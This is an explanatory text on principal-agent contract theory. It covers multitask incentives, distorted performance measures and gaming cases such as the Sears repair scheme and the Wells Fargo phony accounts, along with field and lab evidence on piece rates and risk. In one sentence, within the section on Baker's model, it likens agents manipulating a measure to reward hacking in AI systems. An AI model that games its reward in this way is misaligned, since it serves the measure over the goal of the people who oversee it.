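The third row refers to another theorem in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. If the principal knows the average result of each action but not how results vary around it, a linear contract again has the best guarantee. This assumption may describe many employers better than Carroll's model does, since averages are much easier to estimate than full distributions.

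In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent must be able to pay the principal when output is very low, because bell-curve noise puts no lower limit on output. Their model therefore suits a well-off contractor better, while Carroll's, in which the agent can never pay the principal, better suits a worker with little money.

The two models also differ on the size of the share. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the share falls as output gets noisier, while in Carroll's it depends only on the cost and average result of the known action. If sales figures became much more erratic, an employer would cut the commission under the first theory but keep it the same under the second.

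None of these explanations covers every common contract. Holmström notes that companies often pay a bonus that is linear only within a range of performance, with limits at the top and bottom. Those limits recreate the salesman's incentive to move orders between months. Either companies have reasons for the limits that these models leave out, or they tolerate the gaming.

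## What happens when the measure is not the goal?

Making pay linear doesn't fix a bad performance measure. A linear commission removes the salesman's reason to move orders between months, but it doesn't stop him from selling customers things they don't need, because he still earns a commission on each of those sales. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, distinguishes gaming that comes from the shape of the pay schedule from gaming that comes from the performance measure.

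In most of the models so far, pay could depend on the result the principal cared about, although luck also affected that result. But often no court could verify what she cares about, such as her customers' goodwill or the condition of a machine in ten years. She must then base pay on a substitute measure, which can be noisy, misaligned or both. A noisy measure moves for reasons unrelated to the agent. A misaligned measure responds to the agent's actions, but not in proportion to their value to the principal. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterizes performance measures by these two properties, which he calls risk and distortion.

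A principal can reduce noise by averaging more readings, but averaging does not correct misalignment between the measure and the goal. Sears used to pay its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. An accountant could presumably calculate those profits quite accurately, but mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they didn't need. California officials prepared to close the company's repair business across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

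### Teaching what the test measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to focus on the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The standard model can't represent this argument because its agent has only one task.

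Suppose a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and e₂ into reasoning, which nobody can measure. A unit of either is worth 1 to the school. The teacher's cost is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − e₁ − e₂.

The first two terms make each kind of work more tiring the more the teacher does of it. The third makes each kind more tiring the more he does of the other. The last two mean that he enjoys some teaching and would do it without a bonus. The school pays him a fixed wage plus a share α of the measured result.

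| Share paid on test results | Effort on basic skills | Effort on reasoning | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| First-best | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

If basic skills were the teacher's only task, a share of 1 would give the first-best outcome, because the test has no noise. When he must also teach reasoning, a share of 1 does no better than a fixed wage, because he puts no effort into reasoning. The best share is 0.5.

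With p₁ and p₂ for the value of each task, the general formula for the best share is

α = (p₁ − p₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it rises with effort on the other task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort, which is one half in the example. The numerator is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator grows with the noise in the measure, much as in the single-task formula. If the test were noisy enough that rσ² equaled 1, the best share would fall from 0.5 to about 0.29.

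If reasoning is worth 2 instead of 1, the numerator is zero, and the school should pay a fixed wage even though the test is perfectly accurate. If it is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean paying the teacher for bad scores. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an agent who can lower his measured performance without effort would then do so, which makes zero the best share.

Teaching basic skills can also make it easier to teach reasoning, in which case C₁₂ is negative and the best share is higher than it would be for basic skills alone. The disagreement about test-based pay is therefore partly about the sign and size of C₁₂, and arguing about the accuracy of the tests can't settle that.

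### When the agent only divides his time

The tasks compete most strongly if the burden of the agent's work depends only on his total hours. He then spends all his time on whichever task pays more, and does both only if an extra hour pays the same on each. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström concludes that when one task is poorly measured, the principal should therefore weaken the incentive on the other.

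For example, suppose a worker puts effort e₁ into quantity and e₂ into quality, at a cost to him of ½(e₁ + e₂)². His work is worth 2√(e₁e₂), so it is worthless without both. The firm measures quantity perfectly, but its measure of quality is noisy, with rσ² equal to 4. The best bonus rate is then 0.2 for both. The single-task formula also gives 0.2 for quality, but it gives 1 for quantity. If the firm has no measure of quality at all, the best rate for both is zero, and the worker, on a fixed wage, does useful work only if he is willing to do some work without a bonus.

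Holmström and Milgrom explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Suppose a builder is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. If the value of the job is the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours he spends on care, the homeowner asks for five hours on each, making the job worth 25. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to spend all his time on speed, making the job worth nothing. This result holds even if the builder is risk-neutral.

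Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this to standardized work, which lets commercial buyers specify and check quality. Another possibility they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would invalidate any deadline. The model implies a bonus of exactly zero only if the builder is indifferent between tasks. If he had some preference for careful work, a small bonus might do no harm.

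### Paying for worthless work

The teacher's bonus pays for useful work but displaces other useful work. A bonus can also do harm when the tasks don't compete, because the agent may spend effort on things that raise the measure but have no value. Baker's model isolates this problem.

Let p list how much each kind of effort adds to the principal's goal, and let g list how much each adds to the measure. The work is worth

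p·e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …,

and the measure is g·e plus noise with variance σ². Effort costs ½|e|², which is half the sum of the squared efforts, so doing more of one task doesn't make another harder. An agent who gets a share α of the measure chooses e = αg. His effort follows the measure exactly, and p has no influence on it. The surplus, after the risk premium, is

α p·g − ½α²(|g|² + rσ²),

and the share that maximizes it is

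α = p·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

Suppose the measure counts useful work and manipulation equally, but only useful work has value. Then p = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). If there is no noise, the best share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Share | Useful effort | Manipulation | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
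| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A share of 1 gets the first-best amount of useful work, which is worth 1 and costs the agent 0.5. He spends another 0.5 on manipulation, so the total surplus is zero. The principal bears this loss because she must pay him enough to cover all his costs, including the cost of deceiving her. Cutting the share slightly below 1 is worthwhile because it barely reduces the surplus from useful work, which is at its peak, but saves a full unit of waste for each unit of manipulation it prevents. In AI systems, the counterpart of this manipulation is reward hacking.

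The best share here is 0.5, which yields a surplus of 0.25. A perfectly aligned measure with rσ² = 1 gives the same results. Either fault alone halves the possible surplus of 0.5. With both faults, the best share falls to one third and the surplus to about 0.17.

Without noise or risk aversion, Gibbons writes the best share as (|p|/|g|) cos θ, where θ is the angle between p and g. The first factor only adjusts for scale. If the firm records sales in cents instead of dollars, g becomes 100 times larger and the share 100 times smaller, and nothing else changes. The angle matters much more because the best contract achieves a fraction cos² θ of the first-best surplus. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the best contract achieves half the first-best surplus. At 90 degrees, the measure responds only to things the principal doesn't care about, and paying the agent based on it achieves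 nothing.

This loss does not depend on risk aversion. In the earlier analysis, an owner with a risk-neutral agent could avoid the problem by selling him the project. Selling doesn't solve the problem if part of the value, such as her firm's reputation, stays with her whatever the contract says.

### Why a good track record is not enough

A principal who needs a measure will probably look for one that has moved with her goal in the past. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. In the same decade the psychologist Donald Campbell argued for what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the statistic and the activity it was supposed to monitor. School tests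 were one of his examples.

Baker's model contains a simple mechanism for both laws. Suppose that before the bonus, agents did varying amounts of useful work out of interest and nobody manipulated anything. The measure then matched the value of the work exactly, so the two were perfectly correlated in past records. Once agents get a share of the measure, they add a unit of manipulation for every unit of useful effort the bonus adds. Nobody could have learned this from the old records, because they contained no manipulation. If agents also differ in their scruples, the least scrupulous will now have some of the best scores.

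A measure can correlate with the principal's goal and still give the wrong incentives, even if no one manipulates it. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager on an earnings bonus will neglect the long run. Conversely, if luck has a huge effect on the principal's goal but none on the measure, the correlation will be weak, but paying on the measure may still give exactly the right incentives. Gibbons's test for a measure is whether it induces valuable actions. The principal has to ask what the agent could do to raise the measure and whether she would want him to do it.

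Managers noticed the problem before economists could model it. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases involving politicians, soldiers, doctors, professors and directors of orphanages. He blamed a fascination with objective criteria and too much attention to highly visible behavior. Gibbons admits to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic agency model cannot represent the situation Kerr's title describes.

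### Factories, schools and a bank

These effects are hard to study because researchers must observe what management can't. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories that introduced a bonus for quantity. Management saw only how much each worker produced, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked the quality. Their 2013 working paper used more than 2,200 data points on 126 workers.

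Among workers whose base pay was a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Workers whose base pay was already a piece rate produced only a little more, and the working paper found no effect on their quality. The published version makes the narrower claim that the trade-off was statistically significant only for the flat-wage group. Consistent with the multitask model, workers on piece rates may have already shifted most of their attention to quantity, so the bonus had less attention to divert from quality. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence for the model than the fall in quality alone, but the piece-rate result doesn't show that the bonus did no harm to quality in that group.

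Schools provide more dramatic cases. In 1989, according to a newspaper report that Holmström and Milgrom cite, a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. In Atlanta, test results showed extraordinary gains and losses within a single year. Holmström reports that investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. In 2015 a court convicted 11 teachers of racketeering, and some went to jail.

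Holmström says the current debate is more about teaching to the test than about cheating. The Atlanta case provides no evidence on teaching to the test, since altering an answer sheet takes little time away from teaching. It does show that some people will cheat to raise a measure, and pay was not the only pressure on them. Holmström links the scandal to the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law that made schools accountable for test results, and says those responsible described excessive pressure to perform.

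Wells Fargo's branch managers earned bonuses for selling more products to existing customers, and for years this part of the business was highly profitable. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The phony accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. By the time of Holmström's lecture in 2016, Wells Fargo had paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees had resigned or lost their jobs, and the chief executive had resigned. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost it far more. The bank checked its managers' results daily, but checking more often couldn't help when phony accounts counted the same as real ones.

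Neglect can be harder to detect than fraud. A slight delay in repairing a backup system, for example, looks harmless on any given day. Holmström thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results probably helped cause the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico by compromising safety.

Scandals can't show how common such damage is, since bonus plans that work rarely make the news. Some evidence suggests that firms consider these faults when choosing measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined car dealership managers' contracts, using two indicators of each measure's risk, two of its distortion and one of how easily a manager could manipulate it. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best measure available, and its properties affected how much weight they gave it. They appeared to use other measures to balance the incentives that the main bonus created.

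### Weaker incentives, or a different owner

The simplest remedy is to tie less pay to the measure. This reduces useful effort, as the first two rows of the Baker example show, and it works best with people who will do a reasonable job without the incentive. Holmström and Milgrom think this explains much of why so many employees earn fixed wages even when good measures of some of their work exist.

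Independent contractors usually face much stronger incentives than employees, and the model also explains this. Suppose a driver makes deliveries in a van. If the firm owns the van, a high rate per delivery will lead him to drive it hard and skip the maintenance, so the firm pays him a wage. If he owns the van, he bears the cost of wearing it out. A low rate per delivery might now make him too gentle with it, so the firm should pay him well for each one. Ownership gives him a reason to look after the van even though nobody can measure his care, but it makes him bear the risk in the van's value as well as in his deliveries. Employment is therefore better in the model when the agent is very risk-averse, or when his output or the value of the asset is very noisy.

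Fast-food chains fit this pattern. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to profit or sales. The restaurants were otherwise very similar.

Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied makers of electronic components, which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of whether a district had in-house salespeople was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. Holmström and Milgrom offer two explanations. Employing salespeople may transfer the value of customers' goodwill to the firm, or it may make it easier to stop them from selling other companies'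 products. The data on sales forces don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing the job

If two tasks interfere with each other, the firm can give them to different people. Holmström and Milgrom show that when two identical workers put in different amounts of total effort, the firm should give one of them all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all the tasks that are hardest to measure. The first worker gets strong incentives and works harder, while the second gets weak incentives. Holmström mentions a proposal to apply this to schools by having some teachers specialize in soft skills, with no responsibility for narrow test results.

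In this model, two workers should never share responsibility for the same task. The rate needed to make someone work on a task is the same whether he does all of it or half, so sharing means paying a second risk premium for the same work. However, Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, shows that joint accountability can be best when multitask problems are severe or risk matters little, and that firms should sometimes share poorly measured tasks among several people. To choose between the two designs, a firm would have to know whether risk or distortion was its bigger problem.

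Some tasks can't be separated at all. A factory can't give the speed of a seam to one worker and its straightness to another.

A firm can also reduce the competition for an agent's time by restricting what else he may do. Suppose an hour of an employee's time is worth $40 to the firm, and he could spend t hours a day on a side business that earns him 60t − 10t² dollars. He works on it until one more hour would earn him no more than an hour's commission from the firm.

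In the model, his total working time depends only on the commission, so if the firm bans his side business, all the time he would have spent on it goes to the firm. With a commission of $30 an hour, he spends 1.5 hours on the side business and earns $67.50 from it. The firm would have gained $60 from that time, so the side business is worth allowing. With a commission of $10 an hour, he spends 2.5 hours on it and earns $87.50. The firm would have gained $100, so it is better to ban the side business and compensate him through his wage.

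The ban has a cost, because one hour a day on the side business would have earned $50 instead of $40. But Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can more easily forbid an activity, such as personal phone calls, than limit it. They also show that the firm may ban the more valuable of two private activities, because the employee would be tempted to spend too much time on it.

The model predicts that people with strong performance pay have more freedom and that those whose work is hard to measure face more rules. Holmström therefore defends bureaucracy as part of the solution to an incentive problem, though he concedes that people hate it because it discourages initiative.

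### Relying on judgment

A supervisor can often see things that no court could verify. At Citicorp, part of a currency trader's bonus depended on how well the bank's salespeople thought he had handled their clients' orders, even though the bank could calculate his trading results daily. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, paid about half of a worker's compensation as a bonus based on a supervisor's view of his cooperation, dependability and innovation.

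Gibbons also cites evidence that such judgments contain information. Rachel Hayes and Scott Schaefer found that the part of chief executives' pay that current performance measures could not explain predicted their firms' future performance, so boards apparently knew something that was not yet in the figures.

Because no court can enforce a bonus based on judgment, the worker has to trust the firm to pay it. A firm that denies he earned it saves the money at once but loses the benefit of his trust afterwards. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 and the trust is worth $1,000 a year to the firm, indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, that trust is worth $20,000 today, so the firm pays. At 15%, it is worth about $6,700, so the firm would rather cheat. Subjective bonuses therefore suit stable firms with long relationships, and workers have good reason to doubt them when a firm is in trouble.

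Supervisors' judgment also affects promotions and future pay. Holmström argues that the desire to impress a boss can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary. But supervisors notice some kinds of work more than others, so an ambitious employee will favor the visible tasks, just as he would under a bonus. He may also waste time flattering the people who judge him. Firms can weaken these incentives by basing pay and promotion partly on seniority.

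### Keeping the agent guessing

If an agent knows exactly how a measure works, he can work to improve the measure rather than achieve the goal. Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to learn the whole subject. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar suggestion for English hospitals, which had learned to game a published list of performance indicators.

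Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it helps to leave the agent unsure how he will be paid. In their model, the principal wants the agent to balance his effort between two tasks, one of which is easier for him, but only he knows which. No menu of published linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. The principal can instead commit to choosing by coin toss between two pay schedules, each favoring a different task, and the agent has to work before he knows which one applies.

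Suppose an agent has 8.4 hours to divide between an easy task, which takes an hour a unit, and a harder one, which takes 1.1 hours a unit. If both pay $50 a unit, he does only the easy task and earns $420. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays $100 a unit, while the other pays nothing. Doing only the easy task would earn him either $840 or nothing. If his utility is the square root of his pay, his best choice is to insure himself by doing about 4.4 units of the easy task and 3.6 of the harder one, which earns him either $440 or about $364.

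In the basic model with a single task, adding a lottery to the agent's pay was pure waste. Randomness still has a drawback here, because for any random scheme there is a published contract that gets the same total effort with less risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better overall if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if she doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks, or if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both.

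A randomized scheme does better than every published linear scheme when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise. It also does better when the errors in the two measures are small or closely correlated, so that spreading effort over both tasks does little to reduce the risk from those errors. The comparison leaves out nonlinear contracts, which are hard to calculate and hard for agents to understand.

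The scheme works because the agent fears a bad draw. A risk-neutral agent would care only about the average rate for each task, $50 in the example, and would spend all 8.4 hours on the easy one.

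## Do people respond to incentives, and does risk weaken them in practice?

Wells Fargo's branch managers responded to their bonuses, though not in the way the bank wanted. The theory predicts, more specifically, that people produce more when their pay depends on their output, and that employers tie pay less closely to output when luck affects it more. Field studies support the first prediction well, but economists have had much more trouble finding evidence of the second in real contracts.

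### Windshields

Between 1994 and 1995, Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields, switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windshield. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. Profits also rose, which suggests that hourly pay had been the wrong system for the company.

Some of that gain came from a change in who did the work rather than from greater effort. Piece rates pay a fast installer more than a slow one, so they change who wants the job. Suppose one installer in a shop fits four windshields a day and another fits two. If the slower one leaves and someone as fast as the first replaces him, average output rises by a third, from three windshields to four, without anyone working harder.

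In the 1996 version of the paper, Lazear estimated the productivity gain at about 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. More than half of it came from the effort of individual workers, and some of the rest came from turnover and hiring. The company passed on about half of each worker's own productivity gain as higher wages. Differences in output between workers also grew, as the theory predicted.

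An employer benefits from better recruits as much as from harder work. But an installer who moves to Safelite leaves another employer, so Safelite's gain from selection is partly that employer's loss.

### Trees

Safelite chose when to change its pay system, so anything else that changed in those months could also have affected output. Payroll records can be even more misleading. Tree-planting firms in British Columbia pay more per tree on rocky or overgrown ground, where planting is slower. *On the Elasticity of Effort for Piece Rates* showed that, as a result, an ordinary regression on one firm's records makes it look as if planters work less when the rate goes up. Simple regressions can at best bound the effect of piece rates on productivity, and *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects* estimated those bounds at 5% and 32%. In 2000, Harry Paarsch and Bruce Shearer estimated a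 single figure of 21% by modeling how a firm chooses between piece rates and fixed wages.

That figure is reliable only if the model behind it is. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, got a more direct answer by running an experiment at a tree-planting firm. He picked nine of its male planters at random and chose three blocks of land, each with uniform conditions. He split each block into a part where the firm paid per tree and a part where it paid a fixed daily wage. The planters were randomly assigned to start under one system or the other, and each worked the same number of days under both on any given block. They didn't know they were in an experiment. The firm told them it had not yet agreed on a price for some of the land, and nobody questioned this.

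Over 120 planter-days, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After weighting by block, Shearer estimated the gain at about 20%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. All nine planted more on piece rates, although one planted only 15 more trees a day and another over 400 more. The gain also varied with the land, from 8% on one block to 31% on another. The firm checked the quality of the planting and found no difference between the two pay schemes.

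Piece rates cut the cost per tree by about 13%, but this overstates the firm's gain. Planters on a fixed wage don't work as hard, so they would accept a lower wage than Shearer's planters received. Allowing for that, he estimated that a permanent switch to fixed wages would raise the cost per tree by only 2.7%. Most of the value of the extra trees goes to compensating planters for their extra effort, as the participation constraint implies.

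The sample of nine men at one firm was small and unusual. The firm paid fixed wages on fewer than 1% of planting days, so its planters had chosen to work for piece rates. They also knew that their usual contracts would soon return, and may have wanted to stay on good terms with the manager. Using a model of the planters' behavior, Shearer estimated that the gain would be at least 21.7% under other planting conditions.

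### Crop shares in Uganda

Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with tenant farmers in Uganda that separated the effect of incentives from the effects of selection and risk. All the tenants had agreed to hand over half their crop, and some then learned that they could keep 75%. Because all of them had signed up on the same terms, the higher share could not have attracted a different kind of farmer.

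Tenants who kept 75% of their crop produced about 60% more than those who kept 50%, using more inputs and planting riskier crops. Keeping a larger share also makes a tenant richer and more exposed to the weather, and either could change how he farms. To test for these effects, other tenants kept 50% and received an extra payment, which was fixed for some and random for others. Both kinds of payment had at most a small effect on output.

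A landlord can lose by offering a tenant 75% of the crop, even if output rises by 60%. If a plot yields 100 when the tenant keeps half and 160 when he keeps three quarters, the larger share raises the tenant's income from 50 to 120 but cuts the landlord's from 50 to 40. The landlord gains only if he can also charge a fixed rent, which a poor tenant may be unable to pay after a bad harvest. The rent problem that limited liability creates can therefore keep incentives weak even when people respond strongly to them.

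### The missing trade-off

None of these studies shows how strong incentives should be when output is noisy. The linear model predicts that the best share, 1/(1 + rσ²c″), falls as the variance σ² rises.

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the studies that had tested whether risk weakens incentives. Most studies of executives compared the volatility of the firm's returns with the fraction of the firm the executive held. Studies of sharecroppers compared the variability of profits or yields with the share of the crop the farmer kept. Studies of retail chains tested whether riskier outlets were more likely to be franchises, which have stronger incentives than company stores. The table counts a relationship only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

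| Group | Studies | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Other work | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

The last group ranges from Japanese subcontractors and sales staff to gold mining in California. If risk and incentives were unrelated, chance would produce one or two significant results in 26 independent studies, so eleven in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction are hard to dismiss as chance. Prendergast points out that journals may also have been more willing to publish results that agreed with the theory.

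A count like this gives large and small studies equal weight and takes only one result from each. One study of executives' bonuses found the predicted relationship in a simple regression, but the relationship disappeared under a more elaborate method, and Prendergast counted the study as finding nothing. Even a generous recount would leave the theory with little support outside executive pay. Casual observation doesn't support it either, since stock options and large bonuses are most common in technology and finance, which are volatile industries.

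### Is a big firm a risky firm?

The best-known evidence for the theory is Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick's 1999 study of American executives. They found that pay was roughly ten times as sensitive to performance at the firms with the most stable returns as at those with the most volatile. John Core and Wayne Guay disputed this finding in a comment, which Prendergast's survey lists among the studies that found the opposite relationship.

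Core and Guay disagreed with Aggarwal and Samwick about how to measure risk. Aggarwal and Samwick measured it in dollars, which makes large firms look risky. A firm worth $50 billion whose value typically moves by 20% a year has a standard deviation of $10 billion, while a firm worth $500 million that moves by 50% has one of $250 million. Executives of large firms also tend to own a smaller percentage of their firms. Core and Guay argued that the dollar measure therefore mostly reflected firm size, and that once they controlled for size, riskier firms gave stronger incentives.

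The theory gives some support to the dollar measure, because σ² in the formula is the variance of the amount that the executive gets a share of. A 1% stake exposes him to typical swings of $100 million at the first firm and $2.5 million at the second. But few executives could afford 1% of a $50 billion company, even if they were willing to take the risk. When firms differ in size, it is therefore hard to tell whether an executive's stake is small because he dislikes risk or because his wealth is limited. Comparing firms of the same size removes that problem, and the results go against the theory.

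Chief executives may also be a poor test of whether risk weakens incentives. Edmans and Gabaix note that chief executives have a very large effect on firm value, so it may be worth paying whatever premium high effort requires. A board that always wants high effort has no reason to weaken the incentive when noise increases, and will pay more instead.

### Who knows what should be done

Prendergast thinks the studies leave out an important variable, the amount of freedom the agent has. He describes a construction company that runs projects in Canada, which it knows well, and in Armenia, which it doesn't. The company pays its Canadian manager a salary and a small bonus, but ties the Armenian manager's pay to the project's profit. The standard model predicts stronger incentives in Canada, where the company can measure a manager's performance more precisely. But headquarters knows how to run a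 Canadian project, so it gives the manager instructions and checks that he follows them. It doesn't know what to tell the manager in Armenia, so it lets him decide and uses profit-based pay to encourage good decisions.

In Prendergast's model, the manager can run the project in one of two ways. Their values have the same average and the same standard deviation, σ, and only the manager knows which is better. He has a slight personal preference for one of them. If the company pays him for effort, he works hard but chooses the one he prefers, which is better only half the time. If it pays him on profit, he chooses the better one, which adds σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, to the project's average value.

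Suppose it costs $50,000 more to measure and reward profit than to watch the manager work, and getting his own way is worth $20,000 to him. On profit pay he gets his own way only half the time, which costs another $10,000 on average. Profit pay is therefore worthwhile if the average gain from choosing the better method, 0.56σ, is more than $60,000. If σ is $50,000 in Canada and $200,000 in Armenia, the gain is $28,000 in Canada and $113,000 in Armenia. The company should then pay for effort in Canada and on profit in Armenia.

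Prendergast assumes that the manager doesn't mind risk, so his model deliberately leaves out the usual reason for weakening incentives. He accepts that this reason exists in reality, and argues only that the value of delegation may outweigh it.

The model also predicts that profit pay is more worthwhile in complicated jobs. Choosing the best of three methods adds about 0.85σ. If σ is $80,000, profit pay is worthwhile with three methods but not with two. The multitask model predicts the reverse, because a complicated job has more parts that the employer can't measure. Both predictions can hold if the result depends on whether the job has a good overall measure. A restaurant's profit covers most of what its manager does, however many decisions he makes, while a test score covers only part of what a teacher does.

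Prendergast's result depends on having such a measure, and it can reverse if uncertainty also makes the measure easier to manipulate. A surgeon judged on patient deaths can lower the number by avoiding difficult cases. Colleagues would notice this in routine appendectomies, but might not in experimental surgery, where nobody is sure which patients are suitable. So a hospital could have good reason not to pay for results where it knows least about what the surgeon should do. Prendergast therefore expects a positive relationship in franchising and sharecropping, where output is fairly easy to measure, but not in every uncertain job.

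### Testing the delegation argument

If firms use output pay when they can't supervise people directly, they should franchise the outlets that are hardest to supervise. Eight studies tested this prediction with measures such as an outlet's distance from headquarters or the number of people living nearby, and all of them confirmed it. Two other studies found that workers with more discretion were more likely to have performance pay.

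These results show that delegation and output pay go together. For delegation to explain the missing trade-off, uncertainty must also lead firms to delegate, and the relationship between risk and incentives should disappear among people with equal freedom. Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study of franchising came closest to testing this. Firms were more likely to franchise in riskier lines of business, but among franchised outlets she found no statistically significant relationship between risk and the royalty rate. This is what Prendergast's argument predicts, though one insignificant result is weak evidence that there is no relationship.

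A 1971 study of farming in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh shows how the mechanism might work. C. H. Hanumantha Rao found that tobacco was much riskier than rice, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest. Land that suited rice was usually unsuitable for anything else, so rice farmers had few decisions to make when prices changed. Tobacco farmers had more opportunities to respond, and more to gain from responding well.

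The delegation argument may also explain why the evidence on executives is mixed. A board that barely constrains its chief executive can't respond to uncertainty by giving him more freedom. Prendergast offers this as a possibility, and testing it would require data on what boards control. Much of the other evidence for the argument comes from the same studies that revealed the puzzle, so it is better at showing that delegation matters than at showing how much of the puzzle delegation explains.

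### Who takes the risky job

Another explanation is that people who don't mind risk choose risky work. Suppose a landlord has one crop with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 4. If every farmer had r = 1 and c″ = 1, the formula would give a share of 0.5 for the safe crop and 0.2 for the risky one. But if the farmer who takes the risky crop has r = 0.1, his best share is about 0.71. Someone who looked only at the contracts would see the riskier crop paired with the stronger incentive, even though both contracts follow the formula.

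Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini tested this in 2002 with farming contracts from Renaissance Tuscany. They couldn't observe farmers' attitudes to risk, so they used wealth as a proxy, assuming that richer farmers could bear risk more easily. After accounting for how farmers were matched with crops, they found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent their land for a fixed sum and bear all the risk themselves. This supports the idea that contracts share risk, though it tests only the effect of r in the formula, not that of σ².

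If people do sort themselves this way, employers pay a smaller risk premium on a volatile job than they would have to pay an average worker, because the average worker doesn't take the job. The formula is still useful to an employer who knows her own agent, but comparing contracts across jobs will not reveal the relationship it predicts.

### Have economists measured the wrong noise?

The volatility of a company's shares may be a poor measure of the risk that a particular contract imposes. Random errors in measuring risk usually push an estimated relationship towards zero, so they could explain many of the eleven studies that found no relationship. They are a weaker explanation for the eleven that found a positive one.

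Prendergast makes another point against this explanation. The problem should be worst for ordinary employees, whose rewards often depend on unwritten understandings about raises and promotions. It should be milder for executives and franchisees, because researchers can read their contracts and calculate the risks fairly easily. Yet the evidence from franchising is among the most clearly against the theory.

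A floor on pay, which Budde and Kräkel studied, is also one theoretical reason to expect a positive relationship between risk and incentives in some jobs. Because so many things can influence contracts in the field, several groups of economists have run laboratory experiments, where they can change the noise and keep everything else the same.

### Changing only the noise

In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2019), participants acted as principals and agents. The principals offered a fixed payment and a rate for output, and the agents did sums. When the link between effort and output was noisier, principals raised the fixed payment and cut the rate, as the theory predicts. The cut was small, about 8%.

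The agents produced substantially more under the noisier contracts, even though those contracts gave them weaker incentives, and the principals ended up better off. In the standard linear model, effort depends only on the rate, so it should have fallen slightly. One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone worried that bad luck will leave him with less than he expected can do extra sums as insurance.

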